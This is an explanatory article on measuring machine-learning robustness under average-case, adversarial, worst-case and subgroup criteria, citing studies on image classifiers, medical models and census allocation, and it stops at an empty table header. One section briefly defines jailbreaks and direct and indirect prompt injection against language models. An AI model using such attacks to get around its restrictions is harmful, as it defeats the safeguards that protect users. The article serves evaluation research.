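# Worst-Case and Average-Case Evaluation of Model Robustness

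## Two ways to ask whether a model is robust

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving acceptable outputs when its inputs vary, such as when a photograph is blurred, a user misspells a question, or someone words a request to trick the system. Researchers measure it in two main ways. Average-case robustness is the model's expected performance on inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution. Worst-case robustness is its performance on the most damaging input in a stated set of allowed inputs. A model can score very well on the first measure and very poorly on the second.

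The gap first drew wide attention in image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) trace much of the interest to work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who slightly changed the pixels of images that a state-of-the-art classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier then gave a different label, although the two images typically looked the same to a person. The gap now also matters for language models and for agents, which are language models that can take actions such as browsing the web or running commands.

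### Definitions

A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (an image, a prompt) and returns an output. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ is a number that grows as the output gets worse, where $y$ is the correct answer. The simplest loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. An input distribution $D$ assigns probabilities to the inputs the model might receive, and the average-case risk is the expected loss under that distribution:

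$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

When the loss is either 0 or 1, this is the failure rate. It is also easy to estimate. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the mean over a few hundred or a few thousand random samples is often enough.

Worst-case risk requires no probabilities, only a set $S$ of inputs that could occur:

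$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{(x,y)\in S} \ell(f(x),y)$$

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) takes $S$ to be every input with real probability under $D$. This measure is severe, since with a loss of 0 or 1, a single failing input in $S$ puts it at 1. It is also nearly impossible to compute directly, because a tester would have to go through the whole input space and know the right answer for every input, which is what the model is meant to work out.

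In practice, therefore, researchers mostly compute a hybrid called adversarial risk. They take an ordinary input from $D$, define a set $A(x)$ of allowed changes to it, and look for the worst result within that set:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

For images, $A(x)$ usually contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small amount $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the right answer is the same for the whole set, so nobody has to label the new images. Since $A(x)$ includes $x$ itself, adversarial risk is never below average-case risk, and it is never above worst-case risk as long as the changed inputs stay inside $S$. People still routinely call adversarial risk "worst-case". Gilmer and colleagues object that it is an expectation over starting points and guarantees nothing about the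 worst one. Other measures also fall between the average and the maximum, and *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) is one attempt to balance the two. The choice involves a tradeoff, because training a model against worst-case changes tends to lower its accuracy on unchanged inputs.

The set of allowed changes is one part of the threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they can change or see, and how many attempts they get. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the attacker's computing effort to the threat model. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits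 could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog.

Real attackers often face limits very different from a pixel budget. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or add a large border, as long as viewers can still follow the fight. A spammer has even more freedom and can create an image from scratch. The researchers looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that humans couldn't detect, but found no compelling example.

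### One model, three answers

Suppose a model accepts a million different inputs, users send each of them equally often, and the model fails on 100. Its average-case risk is 1 in 10,000. A tester who tries 1,000 inputs at random has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. The operator of a service with ten million random uses a day should expect about 1,000 failures a day. An attacker who can search through the inputs finds one of the 100 and can use it to make the model fail every time. All of these results are correct for the same model.

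An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the threat model. An attacker who can only guess at random and gets one attempt succeeds 0.01% of the time, the same rate at which an ordinary user encounters a failure by chance. With 100 guesses, the chance of at least one success is about 1%, and with 10,000 it is about 63%.

Attackers seldom need to guess, though. Against an image classifier with white-box access, the usual method is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes which small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, moves the image back into the allowed set if needed, and repeats. The rarity of errors offers little protection against this kind of search. Gilmer and colleagues report that on one synthetic, high-dimensional dataset, an adversary could reliably find errors even when the model's error rate was below $10^{-8}$. Once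 someone has a failing input, they can also reuse it or share it.

Limiting the attacker's moves gives another number. Suppose the million inputs are divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, and the attacker starts from a random user's input and may exchange it only for another in the same block. If the 100 failing inputs lie in 100 different blocks, the attacker succeeds from 10% of starting points. If they all lie in one block, the figure is 0.1%. The average-case risk is 1 in 10,000 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two models.

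### The names of the attacks

Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model fail. Many papers use the term more narrowly, for small changes to an input that the model otherwise handles correctly.

Language models have brought new terms, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has defined. A jailbreak is an attack by the system's own user to get around restrictions on the model's outputs, such as its refusal to help with something harmful. Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. It is direct when the user supplies the text, and indirect when the attacker plants it in something the model will read later, such as a web page.

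The usual summary number is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals in a test set that a judge counts as achieved. The judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether an output is a failure. ASR@N allows N attempts per goal, which matters because a language model normally samples its answers, so the same prompt may produce a failure on one attempt and not on another. The denominator is a list of goals that somebody wrote and doesn't reflect how often people pursue them, so an ASR does not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on such systems, warns against comparing success rates across threat models.

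### Security and safety

People run worst-case tests for two different purposes. One is security, where an attacker chooses the input to make the model fail. For example, a malware author rewrites a program until the detector no longer flags it. The average failure rate matters little here because the attacker is not sampling from $D$. The important questions are whether a failing input exists within the attacker's reach and how hard it is to find.

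The other purpose is safety, where chance or ordinary use supplies the input and nobody means any harm. It may seem odd to bring in an imaginary attacker for this, but Carlini and colleagues give a good reason. Take a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the problem, so random testing can barely distinguish this system from one that never fails. A deliberate search might. And if a powerful adversary tries hard and cannot make the system misbehave, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either. (They list a third motive, comparing machines with human perception, which matters less here.)

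If an attacker can't make the model fail, random inputs are unlikely to cause a failure either, but when an attack succeeds, the tester learns that a failing input exists and very little about how often anyone will meet one. In the million-input example, a successful attack looks the same whether 100 inputs fail or only one does. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) starts from the observation that, in practice, image classifiers vulnerable to worst-case perturbations are relatively robust to random noise.

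Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, offer an analogy from message transmission. To catch accidental corruption on a noisy line, a sender attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver recalculates it. This doesn't stop an intelligent adversary, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so the sender then needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key. A good defence against noise may therefore fail against a deliberate attack. The EU's AI Act also treats the two separately. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 deals with unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities, and names adversarial examples.

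Most real systems face both kinds of input. In a passage of Gilmer and colleagues' paper that gives his own view, Ian Goodfellow said it was too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. He pointed to a comparison of image classifiers in which one defended model beat the undefended one only if attackers accounted for at least 7.1% of use. A much smaller share of attackers can also matter. If 1,000 of the ten million daily uses in the example came from attackers who always succeed, the number of failures would double.

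### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

A tester could find the exact worst case by checking every input if there were only a million, but real input spaces are far too large. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and a common test lets each of them move by up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction. That allows roughly $17^{3072}$ variants of a single picture, a number with more than 3,700 digits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) note in *RobustBench* that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general.

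Testers estimate the worst-case loss by running an attack, which searches for the input that the model handles worst. The loss on the worst input found is only a lower bound, and the true worst case may be much higher. Test error on a random held-out sample is as likely to be a little too high as a little too low, but a weak attack always makes the model look more robust than it is. Uesato and colleagues showed how large this error can be. One defence for image classifiers had an accuracy of 75% under the attack used in its original evaluation, but the same model's accuracy fell to zero under a stronger attack with the same limit on pixel changes.

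A certificate is a mathematical proof that no input in the allowed set can push the loss above some value, so it gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The usual method replaces the attacker's problem with a relaxed version that a computer can solve exactly. The relaxed attacker can do everything the real one can and more, so if the relaxed attacker can't cause a failure, the real one can't either. But the relaxed attacker may be far too strong. According to Croce and colleagues, certificates often significantly understate a model's robustness, especially when the model wasn't trained with certification in mind, so their benchmark leaves certificates out.

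Take the 1,000 blocks again, with failures in 100 of them and a true adversarial risk of 10%. An attack that finds the failure in 60 of those blocks yields an estimate of 6%. A certificate that proves 850 blocks clean leaves 150 in doubt, an estimate of at most 15%. A tester with both results knows that the answer lies between 6% and 15%. (Papers that report accuracy instead of loss have the bounds the other way round: an attack gives the upper bound on accuracy and a certificate the lower.)

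For large language models, usually only the lower bound is available. NIST observes that the algorithms widely used in modern AI lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers rely on, and that current evaluations may miss vulnerabilities that attackers with more time, resources or luck could find.

### The same debate about algorithms

Computer scientists were debating whether to judge algorithms by their average or worst-case performance long before the same question arose about model robustness. The dominant approach scores an algorithm by its worst performance on any input of a given size. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, acknowledges that the main advantage of this approach is that a good worst-case guarantee holds for every application, even if users don't know which inputs matter to them.

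Roughgarden also describes problems that defenders of worst-case analysis have to concede. The simplex method, a procedure from the 1940s for optimising a linear function under linear constraints, routinely handles problems with millions of variables, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which it takes exponential time. The ellipsoid method was the first with a good worst-case guarantee, but it is not competitive in practice, so choosing by worst case would have meant choosing the slower method. Worst-case analysis also fails to rank the deterministic rules for deciding which data to keep in fast computer memory, because for every such rule some sequence of requests makes it miss every time. Roughgarden objects that worst-case analysis assumes an input chosen to make the algorithm perform badly, which he calls "rather paranoid and incoherent" outside security applications. His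 exception for security reflects the same distinction between security and safety.

The average-case approach also has drawbacks, which Roughgarden's *Distributional Analysis* (2020) lists. Someone has to supply the distribution, and the analysis may be manageable only for unrealistically simple distributions. An algorithm tuned to one distribution can fail when the inputs shift. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) uses a newer approach that learns a good algorithm from past problems, but this works only if past problems exist and resemble future ones.

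QuickSort, a standard sorting algorithm, shows how averages can mislead. A common version splits the list around its first element. Its expected running time on a randomly ordered list of $n$ items grows in proportion to $n \log n$, and almost every ordering takes about that long. On a list that is already sorted, the time grows with $n^2$, which for a million items is slower by a factor of tens of thousands. Sorted lists are very rare among all possible orderings, but they are common in real programs, even when no adversary chooses the input.

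## Measures between the average and the worst case

Researchers have defined several measures that lie between average-case and worst-case risk. Each has a setting that moves the result from one towards the other.

| Measure | Question | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| $q$-norm of the loss | How large is the loss when an input changes at random, if large losses count for more than small ones? | The power $q$, from 1 (average) to infinity (worst case) |
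| Probabilistic robustness | How likely is the model to stay correct when an input changes at random? | The share of failing changes that the tester tolerates |
| Worst-subgroup risk | How badly does the model do on the group it serves worst? | The size of the smallest group that counts |

The $q$-norm and probabilistic robustness deal with changes to individual inputs, such as noise in a photograph, while worst-subgroup risk deals with changes in the mix of inputs, as when a hospital starts to see older patients.

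### The q-norm of the loss

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, suspect that what people want from a robustness measure is something in the middle. Their proposal starts from an input $x$ and a random change $\delta$, drawn from a distribution $P$. For images, $P$ might shift every pixel by a random amount of up to $\epsilon$. The tester raises the loss to the power $q$, averages it over the random changes, takes the $q$-th root, and then averages the result over ordinary inputs:

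$$R_q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\big)^{1/q}\Big]$$

With $q=1$, this measure is the average loss under random changes. As $q$ grows, the largest losses dominate the inner average, which in the limit equals the largest loss that any allowed change can cause. This limit requires a smooth loss, because a loss of 0 or 1 could jump at a single point that random changes would never hit. The measure still averages over ordinary inputs, so its limit is adversarial risk, not the loss on the single worst input.

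As an example, suppose we test three classifiers under each of 100 equally likely changes to one photograph. Classifier A has a loss of 0.05 on 99 of the changes and 10 on the other. Classifier B has a loss of 0.1 on 90 changes and 1 on the other 10. Classifier C has a loss of 0.5 on all 100.

| Classifier | $q=1$ | $q=2$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q\to\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 1.00 | 6.31 | 9.55 | 10 |
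| B | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A is best at $q=1$, B at $q=2$, and C at $q=10$ and above, so a tester who looked only at the average and the worst case would never pick B.

The power $q$ determines how rare a problem can be and still noticeably affect the $q$-norm. If the loss is $L$ on a share $p$ of the changes and negligible elsewhere, the $q$-norm is about $L\,p^{1/q}$, which is half of $L$ when $p = 2^{-q}$. That share is about one change in a thousand for $q=10$ and about one in $10^{30}$ for $q=100$.

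The scale also gives different scores to the two models in the earlier example of a million inputs in 1,000 blocks, even though both have an average-case risk of 1 in 10,000. Suppose each input is replaced by a random one from its block. At $q=2$, the model with failures scattered over 100 blocks scores 0.32%, and the model with all its failures in one block scores 0.03%. As $q$ goes to infinity, the scores approach the models' adversarial risks of 10% and 0.1%.

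Rice and colleagues give another reason to keep $q$ finite. If the random change is Gaussian noise, it has no maximum size, so the worst case is as meaningless as it is for an attacker with no limits. The average gives too little weight to high losses, because random noise rarely produces a good adversarial example. An intermediate $q$ gives weight to small regions of high loss without letting extremely rare events determine the result.

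### How to estimate it

A tester can estimate the measure by drawing random changes, raising each loss to the power $q$, averaging, and taking the root. This works at $q=1$ but fails at high $q$, because nearly all of the total comes from rare changes that the draws are likely to miss. With 50 random draws, a tester would miss classifier A's one bad change about 61% of the time. In those cases, the estimate at $q=10$ would be 0.05 instead of 6.31.

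Rice and colleagues instead use path sampling, a technique from physics. A number $t$ rises in equal steps from 0 to $q$, and at each step the tester draws a change with probability proportional to $P(\delta)\,\ell^t$. At $t=0$ these are ordinary random changes. As $t$ rises, high-loss changes become more likely. For classifier A, the bad change makes up 1% of draws at $t=0$, 67% at $t=1$ and 99.8% at $t=2$. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses from all the draws.

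To see why this works, fix one input and write $z(t) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}[\ell^t]$, so that the quantity wanted is $z(q)^{1/q}$. The derivative of $\log z(t)$ is the expected value of $\log \ell$ under the draws at step $t$. Since $z(0)=1$, integrating gives

$$\log z(q)^{1/q} = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_t}\big[\log \ell\,\big]\,dt$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of the draws at step $t$. The right-hand side is the average log loss along the path, and the exponential of an average log is a geometric mean.

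Drawing the samples is the hard part. Rice and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which proposes moves from one change to another and accepts or rejects each so that, in the long run, it visits changes with the right frequencies. When they can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, they use a version that follows the gradient and reflects off the boundary of the allowed set. For rotations and crops, where no gradient is available, they use a random walk.

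They tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, with pixel changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. One classifier had ordinary training, another trained on randomly altered images, and the third had adversarial training, in which the model learns from the most damaging changes an attack can find. The last column gives the loss under a projected gradient descent attack.

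| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random changes | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained model is the worst of the three at $q=1$. It overtakes the ordinary model by $q=10$ and the noise-trained model by $q=100$. Whether adversarial training was worthwhile therefore depends on how rare a problem the user cares about. The two end columns don't show where the order changes.

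At $q=1{,}000$, naive sampling estimated the ordinary model's loss at 1.216, while path sampling estimated it at 4.991 with a similar amount of computation. Rice and colleagues treat the higher estimate as more accurate, though they had no exact value to check it against. Their view seems right, since random draws tend to miss the high losses.

Even 4.991 is far below the 18.142 that the attack found. Path sampling may have underestimated the loss, but the gap also suggests that changes as bad as the attack's are extremely rare among the possible ones. Under rotations, crops, flips and changes of scale, by contrast, the ordinary model's loss rose from 0.444 at $q=1$ to 2.450 at $q=10$ and 4.889 at $q=1{,}000$, close to the highest loss found, 5.625. Only a few numbers define each of these changes, so the bad ones make up a larger share of the possibilities and random sampling is more likely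 to find them.

The main drawback of the $q$-norm is that it's hard to interpret. The operator of a medical scanner can say what failure rate is acceptable, but probably not whether $q$ should be 10 or 100.

### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is easier to explain. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, it is the probability that the model is right after a random change:

$$\text{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta\sim P}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

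The mean of this number over many inputs is an average-case measure, equal to 1 minus the $q$-norm at $q=1$ with a loss of 0 or 1. To get something stricter, a tester can choose a tolerance $\rho$, count an input as robust only if at most a share $\rho$ of random changes make the model fail, and report the share of inputs that pass. As $\rho$ shrinks towards zero, the test approaches the worst-case requirement that no change causes a failure. (It can still miss failures so rare that they have zero probability.)

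Two models can have the same mean accuracy but very different shares of images that pass a tolerance test. Suppose one model is right on 99% of the changes to every image, while another is right on all changes to 99% of images and wrong on all changes to the rest. Both have a mean accuracy of 99%. If an image passes only when the model is wrong on at most 0.5% of its changes, none of the first model's images pass and 99% of the second's do.

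*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the earlier work on probabilistically robust learning, describes the aim as robustness to most changes rather than all. It compares this to smoothed analysis in computer science, which measures an algorithm's average running time when a little random noise is added to the worst input. Smoothed analysis helped explain why the simplex method is fast in practice.

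*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training directly for probabilistic robustness works better than adversarial training. The benchmark covers 229 image classifiers across seven datasets and ten architectures. Some of the methods train on random changes to the input, using either all of the changes or mainly those with the highest losses. A hybrid method, AT-PR, runs an attack from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of failures around it.

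These are the results for one architecture on CIFAR-10, in percent. The attack is a strong one devised by Carlini and Wagner, and the last two columns give mean probabilistic robustness for random pixel changes of up to 0.03 and 0.12.

| Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under attack | PR, up to 0.03 | PR, up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.00 | 97.64 | 47.07 |
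| Random changes | 94.17 | 0.02 | 99.12 | 70.48 |
| Worst random changes | 89.91 | 0.00 | 98.67 | 68.27 |
| AT-PR (hybrid) | 86.35 | 47.39 | 99.68 | 95.46 |
| Adversarial | 83.83 | 49.18 | 99.63 | 94.85 |

The two measures differ widely for the ordinary model. The attack fools it on every image, but 97.64% of small random changes do not.

Adversarial training does well on both measures, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it generally produces probabilistic robustness too. Training for probabilistic robustness does not generally produce adversarial robustness. The model trained on the worst random changes had an accuracy of 33% under projected gradient descent but zero under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the 33% only reflected the weaker attack. Adversarial training did better even than training on the kind of noise used in the test. With Laplace noise of size 0.12, the adversarially trained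 model scored 91.29%, against 65.16% for a model trained on Laplace noise.

Zhang and colleagues cautiously propose that there may be little practical need for separate methods that target probabilistic robustness. However, they count only images that the model classified correctly before any change, reasoning that a model that keeps a wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the unchanged images that the model misclassifies because of adversarial training.

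Multiplying each model's accuracy by its probabilistic robustness gives a rough idea of how often it is right on a randomly changed image. For changes of up to 0.03, the result is about 93% for ordinary training, 93% for training on random changes and 84% for adversarial training. For changes of up to 0.12, it is about 45%, 66% and 80%. So adversarial training pays off if the disturbances are large or if someone is attacking. For a camera with slight sensor noise and no attackers, it makes the model worse. (The calculation ignores wrong answers that noise happens to correct.)

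A later method also weakens the case against targeted training. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) modifies adversarial training to give slightly less weight to the most extreme examples. In a test of one architecture on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the modified method scored 67.12% for probabilistic robustness at the largest noise level, compared with 58.99% for standard adversarial training. Under projected gradient descent, however, its accuracy was lower, at 17.26% compared with 24.04%. Both models had an accuracy of about 50% on unchanged images, so a difference in ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the result. Ranking the two by attack results alone would favor the model that is less robust to random noise.

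### The worst-served subgroup

A model can also do badly because it receives a different mix of inputs. A dosing model that works well for most patients may work poorly for older patients of one ethnic group, and a new hospital may have many more of them. To test for this, the tester looks for the part of the ordinary population with the highest average loss. This is a form of in-distribution worst-case analysis, but it finds a group rather than the single failing inputs that other searches look for.

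Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define the measure as follows. The tester chooses attributes $Z$, such as age and race, and a minimum share $\alpha$ of the population. Let $m(z)$ be the model's expected loss on people with attributes $z$. Worst-subgroup risk is the highest mean loss over any subpopulation that has a share of at least $\alpha$ and differs from the rest only through $Z$:

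$$W_\alpha = \max_{G:\ \text{share}(G)\,\ge\,\alpha} \mathbb{E}\big[m(Z)\mid G\big]$$

The subgroup with the highest mean loss contains the people with the highest expected losses, added in descending order until the group reaches the share $\alpha$. The worst-subgroup risk is therefore the mean loss over the worst-served fraction $\alpha$, and finding it doesn't require a search over all possible groups. Investors use the same calculation, called conditional value-at-risk, to measure the average loss in their worst outcomes.

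For example, suppose the expected loss is 1 for 50% of the population, 2 for 30%, 4 for 15% and 10 for 5%. The average is 2.2. For $\alpha=20\%$, the worst group is everyone with a loss of 4 or 10, and its mean loss is 5.5. The mean loss of the worst group rises to 7 for $\alpha=10\%$ and 10 for $\alpha=5\%$. A tester can also start from the highest acceptable loss and work backwards. If that is 5.5, the model's mean loss is acceptable for every group that makes up at least 20% of the population. Li and colleagues call this 20% threshold a certificate of robustness.

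An equivalent formula is more convenient for estimation:

$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(m(Z)-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The best $\eta$ is the cut-off that separates the worst-served fraction from the rest. In the example with $\alpha=20\%$, a cut-off of 4 gives $4 + (0.05\times 6)/0.2 = 5.5$, as before.

The choice of attributes matters as much as the choice of $\alpha$. If a model fails at random on 10% of people, regardless of age, worst-subgroup risk by age is 10% for every $\alpha$. If $Z$ includes everything about each case, even the correct answer, the worst 10% is the set of failures and the risk is 100%. Using too few attributes can also hide a problem. In data on warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between patients, Li and colleagues found that a model's error varied much more across combinations of age and race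 than across either alone.

### Estimating worst-subgroup risk

Nobody observes $m(Z)$ directly. Each patient in the test data supplies one loss, which may be high because the model serves such patients badly or because of bad luck. Li and colleagues deal with this in stages:

1. Divide the test data into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes.
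3. In the part set aside, select the people with the highest predicted losses and apply the formula above to the predictions.
4. Correct the result by the average gap between the actual and predicted losses of the people selected.
5. Repeat with each part in turn and average the results.

Without the correction in step 4, any error in the second model would pass directly into the estimate. The correction nearly cancels out the predicted losses, leaving roughly the mean actual loss of the people whom the second model selected. Statisticians call such an estimator debiased. Under the conditions that Li and colleagues state, its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, even if the second model's error shrinks more slowly, so ordinary confidence intervals can be used.

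The estimate is likely to be too low. If the second model picks the wrong people, their mean loss will be lower than that of the true worst group, so a weak search for subgroups, like a weak attack, makes the model look better than it is.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) adds the option of holding the distribution of some variables fixed. Suppose a regulator wants to know what would happen if doctors ordered a blood test more often for the same kinds of patients. An unrestricted search for the worst group might return one that is simply older. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore require the worst group to have the same distribution of, say, age and disease as the full population, and let only the test orders vary. Their estimator learns a separate cut-off for each kind of patient from the data, then applies a similar correction.

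They acknowledge that small groups require a lot of data, and that the second model may smooth over a rare pocket of high loss and so understate the risk. The method can change how often events occur in the data but can't add new ones, so data from an emergency department won't show how a model performs in intensive care.

Li and colleagues say that Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator is not in fact debiased, because it treats the cut-off as a separate unknown, and that the proof contains errors. If they are right, the stated confidence intervals are unreliable. The estimates may not differ much, because $W_\alpha$ is a minimum over the cut-off, so a small error in the cut-off barely changes it.

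### Does it anticipate performance elsewhere?

Both teams checked their estimates against new data. Subbaswamy and colleagues used a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with records from a hospital that ordered a certain lab test for 11% of patients. A second hospital had similar patients but ordered the test for 23%. In the first hospital's data, the worst-case group also had a 23% testing rate when it made up 39% of the sample. The model was less accurate at the second hospital than at the first, and its accuracy there roughly matched the estimate for this group, well within the 95% confidence interval.

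This result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of hospitals in the same health network, and the researchers used the second hospital's known ordering rate to decide which estimate to compare. The drop in accuracy was also small. A worst-case estimate is meant to be a limit on how bad performance gets, and there is no particular reason to expect performance at a new hospital to fall exactly at that limit.

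Li and colleagues tested whether worst-subgroup risk helps to choose between models. They estimated it for four land-use classifiers on satellite images from before 2014, then tested the classifiers on images from 2016 to 2018, including those from Africa, where all four were weakest.

| Model | Accuracy, earlier images | Average loss, earlier images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later images from Africa |
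|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

On the earlier images, the models had nearly the same accuracy, and DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. CLIP WiSE-FT, which was pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs and then adapted to this task, clearly had the lowest worst-subgroup risk, and it performed best on the later images. However, Li and colleagues included it because earlier work had already found it robust, so the test was not a blind forecast. Four models are also too few to show how often the method would identify the best one.

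The measure can be informative even when it doesn't change which model is chosen. Li and colleagues compared four ways of predicting warfarin doses for 4,788 patients. Plain linear regression did about as well as the more complex methods at every group size, down to the worst 5% of patients. But for all four methods, the loss in that worst 5% was up to six times the average.

### Worst by which metric?

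All the measures described so far use a given loss function. But Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024) argue in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* that the population on which a model is least accurate is not necessarily the one for which people using the model make the worst decisions.

Their example is an emergency room with a limited supply of some treatment and two types of patient. For the first type, outcomes are hard to predict, but these patients almost never need intensive treatment. For the second, predictions are fairly accurate, but some patients need the treatment much more than others. A search for the mix of patients with the lowest accuracy would fill the room with the first type. Doctors would hardly notice the model's mistakes, because so few patients need the treatment that almost any allocation is fine. A room full of the second type is a better test,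 even though the model is more accurate for each patient, because the limited treatment has to go to those who need it most.

Average error can also be misleading when predictions are used only to rank patients. A model that overstates everyone's risk by the same large amount has a large average error, but it still ranks patients correctly, so the ten it selects for treatment would be the ten at highest risk.

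Ren and colleagues define a decision loss that compares the result of acting on the predictions with the best result possible if the true outcomes were known. This loss makes the search for the worst case much harder, because whether one patient gets treated depends on who else is in the cohort, so the tester can't score people one by one and collect the worst. They let both the mix of cohorts and the mix of people within each cohort vary, and they find bad mixes with an approximate algorithm. In small tests with eight people per cohort, the algorithm usually reached more than 80% of the value that a standard solver found.

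They applied it to US census data, treating each state as a cohort. The task was to allocate limited help to people who were unemployed or had low incomes. One loss measured how well the help reached the people who qualified, given a fixed number of places. Other losses let the cost vary from person to person or measured how unequally the allocation treated racial groups. For each loss, they found the worst population and then evaluated that population under the other losses.

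In predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, the population that was worst for accuracy produced only 14% of the allocation loss found in the population that was worst for allocation. A tester who searched only for the lowest accuracy and treated the allocation loss there as the worst case would have understated that loss about sevenfold. This is one striking figure from many comparisons, but populations that were worst by one metric often differed substantially from those worst by another. They also contained different people. When Ren and colleagues searched for the highest prediction loss on employment, the search gave weight to confident mistakes of every kind, whereas their search for the most unequal treatment favoured unemployed non-white people whom the model correctly flagged for help and employed white people whom it flagged by mistake.

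## Searching for the worst failures among ordinary inputs

Besides badly served subgroups, a tester can look for single inputs that make the model fail, and accept only inputs that ordinary use could produce. A photograph then has an awkward camera angle instead of doctored pixels, and a prompt is one that a user might really type. The case for this form of in-distribution worst-case analysis has four premises:

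1. Ordinary inputs that make the model fail can turn up without an attacker.
2. If these inputs have a small enough share of the probability, a random test set will miss them.
3. A search can find them.
4. The failures that it finds reveal something about how the model generalises, beyond the inputs themselves.

The first premise is true almost by definition, but it doesn't establish how often such inputs occur. The second is a matter of arithmetic, and the third and fourth need to be tested by experiment.

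### Small changes of camera and light

To stay inside the ordinary distribution, a tester has to know what it contains, and nobody knows this for photographs collected from the internet. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, therefore rendered their own images from 3D models of objects in 11 categories, showing each object about 1,000 times with different cameras and lights. Ten numbers describe the camera's position, the point it faces, its rotation and its field of view. Each scene has one to four lights, each described by another 11 numbers. The researchers drew all these numbers at random from fixed ranges, gave every object the same plain material and kept the background constant. An image counts as in-distribution if its numbers lie within the ranges, and its correct label is known from the 3D model.

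They trained seven classifiers on roughly half a million of these images. Their search method, CMA-Search, imitates evolution:

1. Start from the camera settings of an image that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Draw a batch of random variations on those settings, render them and run the classifier on each.
3. If the classifier gets one wrong, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the variations that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the right answer, and centre the next batch on them.
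5. Give up after 15 rounds.

The method needs no gradients, which helped because gradient descent was poor at finding failures with so few numbers to adjust. The attack rate is the share of correctly classified starting images from which the search reached a failure. The table gives the size of the change as a percentage of the range the settings can cover.

| Model | Accuracy | Attack rate, camera | Mean change | Attack rate, light | Mean change |
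|---|---|---|---|---|---|
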